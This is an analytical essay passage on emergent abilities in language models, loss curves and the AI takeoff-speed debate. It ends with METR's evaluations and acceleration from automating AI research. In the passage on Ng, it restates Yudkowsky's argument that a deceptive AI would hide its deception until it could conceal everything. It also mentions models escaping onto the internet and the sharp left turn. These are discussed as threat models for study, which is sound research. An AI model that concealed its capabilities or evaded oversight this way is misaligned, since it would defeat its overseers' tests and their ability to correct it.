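On one reading of Pachocki's account, unpredictable abilities would have a common source that developers can measure, and developers could use the loss to forecast major changes. Raschka says the loss still correlates remarkably well with models' perceived performance on real tasks. The mathematical breakthroughs also fit this reading, since they came soon after the loss began to fall again.

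The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only 13 models from one company. Almost anything that improved over those four years would line up with the curve, and OpenAI was improving its reinforcement learning throughout. Lower loss may have made research-level mathematics possible in 2026, but the curve cannot separate its effect from that of better reasoning training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew the opposite conclusion. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the chart's vertical axis. OpenAI matched abilities to loss values only after its models had shown those abilities. The chart therefore shows where abilities appeared but doesn't explain why mathematics changed at 0.76 rather than 0.85.

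Both readings can be true, because researchers may be able to measure and even predict the loss without knowing which abilities a model will have at the next value. They can sometimes use hints or fine-tuning to predict success on a task, but they have to choose the task first. Pachocki names no abilities in his own forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and according to Yang, he expects some for which no tests yet exist.

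The time researchers have to develop those tests depends on what caused the break. From 0.76, the loss would reach that range in about five or six months at the 2026 rate, but in roughly three years at the earlier rate.

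## How both sides of the takeoff debate used the findings, 2022 to 2024

Yudkowsky's complaint about OpenAI's loss chart in 2026 repeated one he had made to Christiano in late 2021, months before Wei and colleagues published their graphs. His example then was GPT-3, whose loss stayed near the earlier trend but whose abilities surprised many people.

### The 2021 exchanges

Christiano expected slightly weaker but already very valuable systems to come before any AI that could transform the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online discussion, Yudkowsky replied that one can find something continuous in almost any history, but the outcome may still be abrupt. He compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to almost none after 10,000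 generations, but if each produces 1.001, they grow to about 22 million. Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed the general idea that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth functions. The reactor comparison shows that a tiny change in one quantity can transform another, but it does not show that AI has such a threshold.

Yudkowsky thought the decisive system would have a "real core of generality", which would let it master many domains at once, as humans can and chimpanzees can't. Christiano asked whether curves of loss against model size would look distinctive when a model reached that core. Yudkowsky asked whether the invention of the transformer had made such curves jump. Christiano thought it had not, partly because when transformers arrived, researchers weren't yet testing models on the tasks where transformers help most. Yudkowsky then said that a smooth curve would be only weak evidence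 against his view, because the new technology might first show its strength on less popular tasks. If so, a smooth curve can't be evidence for his view either.

A second discussion, between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, returned to GPT-3. Yudkowsky asked how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2, and whether any metric would capture the qualitative change that many people felt. Christiano wanted to talk about a practical application instead, and pointed out that developers had spent about a hundred times more on GPT-3 than on GPT-2. Neither thought GPT-3 was very useful. Yudkowsky blamed its incompleteness, comparing it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations, while Christiano said it was "still really dumb".

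The most direct argument about loss was in an online thread that November, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*. Matthew Barnett posted a graph of language models' perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. He estimated that GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, names the main participants.

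The writer Gwern answered that perplexity was the wrong thing to measure. He wrote that nothing about a loss of 0.80 bits per character makes it obvious that a model will be useful at that loss and largely useless at 0.90. The lower loss makes a 100-character text about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as probable, but we can't tell from this what the model can do. Gwern imagined asking a forecaster at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, and the forecaster could only offer to extend the loss curve. He also guessed that the curve was smooth because it averaged hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs, an explanation similar to the later quantization model.

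Yudkowsky agreed and called the gradualist argument a "shell game". He said its supporters pointed to smooth trends underneath jumpy abilities and then told people to expect smooth abilities too. He argued that someone who had watched AI develop on other planets might know which abilities appear at which loss, but nobody on Earth did. Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to use gradual trends to predict revenue, the jobs AI would do, or scores on any existing benchmark, and he challenged Yudkowsky to name a better measure.

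In another reply in the thread, a commenter went further and predicted that abrupt relationships between perplexity and performance would be harder to find than smooth ones. The commenter cited a Google chatbot whose human ratings for sensible and specific answers had improved almost linearly as perplexity fell, but said arithmetic might be an exception. Wei and colleagues' lists of BIG-bench tasks soon suggested that exceptions were common, although the count depends on the metric.

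Gwern and Yudkowsky had a strong case that a loss curve doesn't show which abilities come next. But they did not show that the missing abilities would arrive in one large step, since an ability can emerge gradually even when nobody knows where its threshold lies. Christiano's argument was weak for a different reason: he relied on measures that people already tracked, while the dispute was about abilities that nobody was measuring.

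Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on a bet about whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. The bet was a poor test of their disagreement because it concerned when an ability would arrive, and either result could fit a smooth loss curve. Astral Codex Ten reports an informal survey in which readers' median answer still moved towards Yudkowsky, from 5 before the debate to 7 after it, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky).

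### Steinhardt and the first reactions to the graphs

In January 2022, Jacob Steinhardt began a series of blog posts called *More Is Different for AI*, after Anderson's essay. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he argued that machine learning had repeatedly changed qualitatively as it scaled up, and that people should expect this to continue. He used "emergence" for any such change and "phase transition" for the sharp ones, such as when enough uranium is packed together to sustain a chain reaction. The specialization of labour in larger populations is also emergent, but gradual.

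His evidence came from four episodes:

| Approximate date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Cheap storage made it practical to learn from large datasets |
| 2015 | Faster hardware made deep neural networks the best method for many tasks |
| 2020 | GPT-3 could learn tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
| 2021 | Researchers described grokking |

The gaps between Steinhardt's examples of phase transitions are 20 years, five years and one year, and he concluded that trends would break more and more often. He used this against forecasters who rely on extrapolation, since the growing frequency of broken trends is itself a trend they would have to extrapolate. He admitted that he had chosen the examples himself and that recent ones come to mind more easily, but he offered to bet that more phase transitions would follow.

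The first two episodes were changes in a whole field's methods that took years, and neither required a sudden jump between models. A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, so anyone following prices could see the change becoming affordable. In the next post, *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) described emergent behaviour as new capabilities that nobody designed or intended and that result simply from scaling. Under this description, the capabilities are surprising but can appear at any speed. His conclusion, that future systems will fail in unfamiliar ways, requires only that extrapolation misses some new abilities. He did not argue that those abilities would add up to many years of progress at once.

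Wei and colleagues' paper changed the mind of at least one sceptic of sudden takeoff. The LessWrong user aog had argued that intelligence is not a single coherent thing and that AI would not suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence. In a post sharing the paper, aog wrote that it did not settle the question but was "strong evidence that language models often have surprising jumps in capabilities". aog also listed Steinhardt's series, the grokking paper and the Yudkowsky–Christiano discussion as related reading.

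The paper is good evidence for the sentence aog wrote, but much weaker evidence for the view aog had opposed, which requires many important abilities to appear together. The abilities Wei and colleagues studied emerged at widely different scales, roughly as someone who doubts that intelligence is a single thing would expect. In the short post, aog did not discuss how jumps on separate tasks might combine into a sudden takeoff.

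Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the paper, drew no conclusion about takeoff when they presented it to a wider audience. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), they left open whether more scaling would bring more emergent abilities, and whether it might also bring risks that exist only in future models.

### The sharp left turn

Also in 2022, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) treats the phrase as another name for emergent abilities, because of the sharp bend in the graphs. This mixes up two claims. Soares's scenario is dangerous because good behaviour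 fails to carry over to new situations, and benchmark curves cannot show whether that happens because they measure what models can do.

Soares relied mainly on an analogy with human evolution, which doesn't depend on jumps in benchmark scores. Yudkowsky had used the same analogy against Christiano. Natural selection favoured humans who could chip stone axes and outwit one another, and the resulting minds could also build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for inventing technology, so a small change could greatly improve that ability. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful and would find such easy gains early. Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't affect either argument. If emergent abilities turned out to be entirely a product of metrics, the sharp left turn would lose a possible illustration, but the evolution analogy would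 still be its main support.

### The metric critique as reassurance

Schaeffer and colleagues drew a cautious conclusion that covered only some of the reported abilities. Even before their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023, they and journalists had begun to use it to answer a broader worry about unpredictable AI models. That spring, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, in part because of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

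Stanford HAI's article on the paper told readers that they need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence. Schaeffer said that AGI might still have huge consequences but that "we should be able to see it coming". The article also reported that 25 of 29 metrics showed continuous, linear growth in ability. The underlying test was for unusually large jumps, and it found none on most metrics. That is a weaker result, because a score that wobbles around chance at every model size also has no large jump, even though it isn't growing.

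Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo linked their findings to loss of control in a joint email quoted in Vice's *Scary 'Emergent' AI Abilities Are Just a 'Mirage' Produced by Researchers*. They described a common fear that one model will be trustworthy and the next, slightly larger one will "(unpredictably) become toxic or deceptive or malicious", and replied that they had found "no giant leap of capability". But their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, re-scored answers to arithmetic and other test questions. A model's honesty also depends on what it tends to do, and none of the experiments examined how that tendency changes with size.

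The same email contained a more modest version of the claim. Scoring baseball players by their average hitting distance gives a smooth spread, while scoring them by whether that average exceeds 325 feet gives only zeros and ones. The email described both metrics as valid and said only that the second result should not surprise anyone.

Other coverage varied in its caution. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* said that emergent abilities "may be" an effect of metrics. Communications of the ACM treated the matter as a question about measurement and quoted Koyejo on the need for models that behave predictably. Wired said in March 2024 that sudden jumps are "neither surprising nor unpredictable". A discussion-forum post, *'AI' Large Language Models' Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (Filings, 2024), repeated this claim to readers far outside the field. A reply there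 quoted a later passage of the article, which said that nobody disputes that large models can complete tasks that smaller ones can't. That is Wei and colleagues' literal definition of an emergent ability, so the headline and the article used "emergent" in different senses.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, drew the most sweeping conclusion. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024), he argued that developers who keep testing and monitoring their systems will have "plenty of time" to notice problems, because abilities such as reasoning and deception will grow gradually. He compared exact match to a combination lock, which opens only when every digit is right. A model's score can therefore jump even when the underlying ability has improved steadily. He also expects AI's first attempts at deception to be as obvious as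 his five-year-old daughter's during hide-and-seek, when he heard her tell her brother, in a loud whisper, to send Ng to the wrong room.

Ng's argument goes well beyond the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which assumed a smooth law for errors on single tokens to explain certain test scores. Ng extended that smoothness to deception by comparing AI with children, and then inferred that gradual growth would be slow, although a smooth rise can still be fast.

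Deception is also an awkward example, because a system that is good at it may hide that it is. Yudkowsky had argued to Christiano in 2021 that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would expect to be caught, so it would have a reason to wait to act until it could hide everything. Observers might then see no deception until the skill was nearly complete, even if it had improved steadily. Ng's reassurance depends on tests that can bring out the ability while it is still weak, and he did not explain how to ensure that these tests would detect a capable deceiver.

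### Jumps within a continuous takeoff

Ng also attributed AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol to many years of gradual improvement. This would have supported Christiano's view that takeoff will be gradual, but he was more careful. Before 2015, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. He estimated that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate in about five years. After adjusting for extra hardware and likely errors in the ratings, his best guess was that it arrived ten years ahead of the trend. An early version of AlphaGo had been roughly on trend.

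In AI Impacts' terms, that is a discontinuity of about ten years on one narrow measure. Christiano could accept it because few people had worked on Go before DeepMind put a large team and far more compute on the problem. He expected such jumps to become rarer as a technology attracts more money, because many competing developers will already have taken the easy gains. When Yudkowsky suggested that an AI system might start working only after someone thinks of one missing technique, Christiano agreed that this would happen "all the time for individual AI projects", but he did not expect it at the state of the art.

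On this view, steep curves for single models are compatible with continuous takeoff. The argument assumes that competition fills the gaps between frontier models and that smaller investments pay off before the largest one does. In a discussion with Bensinger about the second assumption, Yudkowsky noted that if a decisive system costs $100 billion, gradual takeoff requires several developers to have spent $10 billion first and gained a lot from it. That in turn requires scaling to be "smooth and without really large thresholds". An emergent ability with great economic value would be a counterexample. The 2022 graphs did not show one, since unscrambling words and matching proverbs earn little money.

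Barnett separated predictability from continuity. Gwern challenged him to find anyone who in 2018 had foreseen what GPT-2 would do at 1.5 billion parameters, or that a model ten times larger would learn from examples in its prompt. Barnett conceded that he couldn't, but replied that this was a far more specific question than whether language models would reach roughly GPT-3's measured level of performance, which people could have extrapolated. Progress can therefore be continuous on a broad measure even when nobody can list the abilities that come with it. The reply doesn't establish that the broad measure is the one that matters for safety, which Gwern had questioned from the start.

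A continuous takeoff isn't necessarily reassuring either. Astral Codex Ten quotes Raemon, a LessWrong writer who found Christiano's scenario potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's. If AI changes the world in many partial steps, people can't plan as if the strategic situation will stay the same until the decisive moment. Some of those steps may be surprising, and fairly unintelligent systems could cause a catastrophe along the way.

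### Policy

The metric critique also reached the US Congress. According to CSET's 2024 explainer, the House Science Committee wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked Wei and colleagues' paper. CSET advised policymakers against drawing that conclusion. It also corrected exaggerated claims about emergence, such as one on the television programme *60 Minutes* that AI systems were "teaching themselves" unexpected skills.

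In its explainer, CSET accepted that smoother metrics can make sudden improvements more predictable, but raised Wei's two objections, that researchers had found these metrics only in hindsight and that all-or-nothing scores often matter more in practice. CSET overstated one result when it said that Schaeffer and colleagues could directly predict the sudden changes from the smooth metric, since they had only fitted a curve to existing models.

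CSET's best example concerns biological weapons. The RAND Corporation had groups of people spend hundreds of hours devising attack plans, some with a language model and some without, and then had the plans scored. The models of the time did not seem to help. Forecasting when a later model would help requires a measure that improves smoothly with scale and tracks the quality of such plans, and CSET saw no easy way to construct one. Even measuring the ability in an existing model was slow, with trials like these finishing almost a year after GPT-4's release. Failing to elicit an ability also doesn't prove that a model lacks it.

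CSET also cites forecasting competitions that Steinhardt organized. In 2021, forecasters greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022. Their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. Both rounds used similar tests and covered a similar length of time, so part of the earlier surprise probably came from the forecasters' expectations rather than from an unusually sudden change in the models.

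The explainer takes no position on takeoff. It warns that a single hazardous ability, such as finding and exploiting critical software flaws, could appear before anyone has prepared a defence. That could happen even during a continuous takeoff, because the task might barely affect any broad measure of AI progress.

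## From a benchmark jump to a jump in AI progress

Wei and colleagues plot scores against compute, while AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Comparing the two requires an estimate of how fast developers increase compute.

### Converting scale into years

A rise in a benchmark score over a k-fold range of training compute takes ln k / ln g years, where g is the factor by which the compute of the largest training runs grows each year. Epoch AI estimates that g has been about 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. A rise over a tenfold range therefore takes about 1.4 years, or about 1.7 years if g is 4.

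Better algorithms shorten these times by letting developers get the same performance from less compute. In an analysis of models up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that greater scale had produced about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. If algorithms produced the other third, they contributed half as much as scale did, and each year's progress was equivalent to having 5^1.5 ≈ 11 times as much compute. The table applies all three growth rates to neighbouring models in the 2022 graphs.

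| Neighbouring models (parameters) | Ratio of compute | Years at 4× a year | Years at 5× a year | Years at 11× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion and 13 billion | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| PaLM, 62 billion and 540 billion | 9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3, 13 billion and 175 billion | 14 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Gopher, 7 billion and 280 billion | 43 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion and 70 billion | 66 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

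Even if a developer had crossed the widest of these gaps overnight, it would have moved only about three years ahead on the compute trend. If compute grows fivefold a year, a five-year leap like the one in computer chess would take about 3,000 times more compute, and a ten-year leap about ten million times more.

Individual developers sometimes get ahead of the trend. GPT-3 came out 15 months after GPT-2 and cost about a hundred times as much to train. If compute rose in the same proportion, the increase equalled almost three years of growth at the later rate, which put OpenAI about a year and a half ahead. The field as a whole then stayed close to the trend. Epoch AI calculates that if training compute had grown four to five times a year from GPT-3, the largest model in March 2023 would have used 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵.

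If all progress became twice as fast, developers would cross the PaLM gap in less than six months, and people would have less time to react. AI Impacts measures a jump against the earlier rate of progress, so the size of the jump would stay the same.

The conversion shows how long an ability takes to rise, but not how valuable the ability is. Compute could grow ninefold at the expected rate and still produce an ability that puts profits or scientific output decades ahead of trend.

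*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looks for such leaps. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might bring a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. By then there had been several runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but he saw no very large jumps. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. This is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time, because OpenAI's later figures show that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, so bigger runs had not yet brought a large fall in loss, at least at OpenAI.

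Faster growth can also put a field years ahead of its earlier trend without any single leap. At the recent growth rate reported in *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grow 100-fold in two years, compared with about four years at the earlier rate. This two-year gain came from a series of models.

All such comparisons depend on the measure. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody can say whether a model was a big leap without a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, and that no such scale exists for AI. A partial solution is to ask how much more compute the older method would have needed to match the new model, much as Hilton and colleagues did for game agents. This requires only a ranking of models, but training an old design at a far larger scale is expensive, and the old design might never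 match the new model.

### Tasks without partial credit

Wei defends exact match on the grounds that a nearly correct answer can be useless. This is also true of many tasks outside benchmarks, such as proving a theorem or entering a password, where a single error is enough to fail.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model that shows how far this argument goes. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes counted in the time a human would need. If T is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, then

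success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model has the same form as the exact-match formula, with task steps in place of tokens. An agent that completes each step with probability r has a 50% chance of finishing ln 0.5 / ln r steps.

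| Reliability per step | Steps completed with even odds | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 95% |

As an agent's per-step reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, it goes from almost always failing a 500-step task to usually completing it. Over the same period, its error rate falls tenfold and the length of task it can manage grows tenfold. The agent passes no special threshold, and someone who tested it on shorter tasks would have seen the improvement coming.

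Success on a single task also rises more slowly than a reader might infer from the table. Going from 10% to 90% requires T to grow 22-fold, or about four and a half doublings. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026, this takes 16 months.

Repeated attempts can make the rise much steeper. Suppose an agent can try a problem 100 times and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 90% while T grows only 1.8-fold, which takes about three months. Real attempts at one problem often fail for the same reason, so the rise would usually be slower. Still, this is a substantial argument for expecting sudden effects, because mathematics and software contain valuable problems whose answers a computer can check.

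An ability becomes useful later for work in which every attempt must succeed. If an agent's hazard rate is constant throughout a task, it reaches 99% success only on tasks about a seventieth as long as those on which it reaches 50%. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, agents' success rate on a given task takes about 22 months to rise from 50% to 99%. Users who need different levels of reliability will therefore adopt the same ability at different times, which spreads out its economic effect.

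The model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 59-minute tasks half the time, it predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, and METR had estimated 15 minutes. But in February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had used a more general formula:

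success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The constant-hazard model is the case k = 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. A value below 1 means that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. This may be because agents recover from some of their mistakes, or the pattern may come from mixing easy and hard tasks.

With k = 0.6, success on one task rises more gradually. Going from 10% to 90% takes about seven and a half doublings of T, or 27 months at the 2026 pace. High reliability is also further away, since a model reaches 99% success only on tasks about 1/1,200 as long as those it completes half the time. These figures are very uncertain. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% time horizon 20 times as long, and Ord notes that the data do not show which is right. In Hamilton's analysis, newer models improved mainly because their hazard rate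 was lower at every stage of a task, while k changed little. The growth in task length therefore doesn't depend on the assumption that Ord gave up.

Real work may also be harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of 33 times would delay practical effects by about five doublings of the time horizon without making them more abrupt, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

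### Abilities that rise together

An agent's success on one long task would barely affect a broad measure of progress. A discontinuous takeoff would require either many abilities to jump together or one ability important enough to change everything else.

Some evidence suggests that abilities share a common cause. A single factor accounts for most of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' benchmark scores. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for each of several AI systems and found that the systems differed mainly in their overall level. They all had much the same order of strengths, with language and memory for facts near the top and action planning near the bottom.

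If one underlying factor drives most abilities, a jump in that factor would make most abilities jump too. But correlations between abilities across models don't show that such a factor exists. Children's height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but a growth spurt doesn't increase a child's vocabulary. Abilities that each improve with compute will also be correlated, even if they have separate mechanisms. Abilities also rank in a shared order across models, from strongest to weakest, which suggests that weak abilities tend to stay behind. These could limit performance on any task that requires both weak and strong abilities.

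The introduction of reasoning models in 2024 came closest to a broad jump. Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by fitting each to earlier results and testing how well it predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best curve had a one-time jump between models that reason at length and those that don't, followed by progress two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure, so the jump is not certain.

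The three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers, and Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. In METR's November 2026 tests, models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers but were weaker at tasks that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The shared factor has therefore not been strong enough to raise judgment as fast as programming.

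### Automating AI research

The most plausible candidate for a single decisive ability is AI research, since an AI that could do all of it would speed up progress in everything else. Research consists of many activities, though, and the slowest one limits the whole. If AI does a fraction f of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old speed,

speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work doubles the pace of progress, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast, so the last few activities to be automated matter most. If they all depended on one missing skill, such as judging which experiments are worth running, a model that gained it could produce a very large jump in the pace. This is the most direct route from an emergent ability to a discontinuous takeoff. These figures exaggerate the effect because they ignore the computing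 time that experiments need, which also limits how fast researchers can work.

Recent evidence shows large gains from partial automation. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that code output could at most have doubled if researchers had spent half their time on work that AI could not speed up and each unit of research needed fixed amounts of coding and other work. An eightfold rise means at least one of these conditions is false. For example, researchers may now write code for many more ideas, but a smaller share of those ideas may turn out to be good. In that case, research has sped up much less than coding.

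METR's evaluations suggest that models are approaching full automation in stages. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR judged the advance roughly on trend. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information, and METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but still considered full automation unlikely.

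Partial automation already seems to affect the pace of progress. In its study of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It also concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. As Christiano's side of the debate predicted, weaker systems are speeding up research before any system can do all of it. A jump is still possible when AI takes over the last research activities, and that possibility deserves more weight than any jump on the 2022 benchmarks.

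### Continuity and foresight

The acceleration at Anthropic also shows that a continuous change can surprise experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the result "very unexpected". Before METR's report, the member of their group who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human research teams before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027.

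No large step in ability caused this revision. According to Mowshowitz, progress could look like a single jump at Mythos only in the scores of Anthropic's public models, and the unreleased models in METR's analysis rule out such a jump. People outside a company may therefore see a jump where its own staff see steady growth.

Even a long, smooth record may not show which forecast is right. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models to METR's time horizons and finds that they match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months in one forecast, while in another the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the time horizons have grown 8-fold and 10-fold, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After two years,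 they have grown 64-fold and about 415-fold.

The atomic bomb, by contrast, was a discontinuity that some people foresaw. In March 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a five-kilogram uranium bomb could release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. The largest conventional bombs of the war contained only a few tons of explosive. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, released the equivalent of more than 20,000 tons. People who knew of the calculation had five years to prepare, but almost everyone else had no warning. On a much smaller scale, people have also correctly forecast steep rises in language models' benchmark scores.

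People need enough time to prepare between the first reliable warning and when an ability becomes dangerous. Suppose a defence takes a year to build. If success on a dangerous task takes 16 months to rise from 10% to 90%, and people start building at 10%, the defence will be ready before success reaches 90%. If repeated attempts shorten the rise to three months, the defence will be nine months late, even though the underlying ability improved smoothly. To finish in time, people would have had to act on a forecast made before the rise began.

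Foresight therefore matters more than continuity when a defence takes longer to build than an ability takes to rise. Continuity also lets people study weaker versions of a system and learn from their failures. Frisch and Peierls could calculate an atomic bomb's power in advance, but nobody could practise on a much smaller one, because a chain reaction requires a minimum amount of material.
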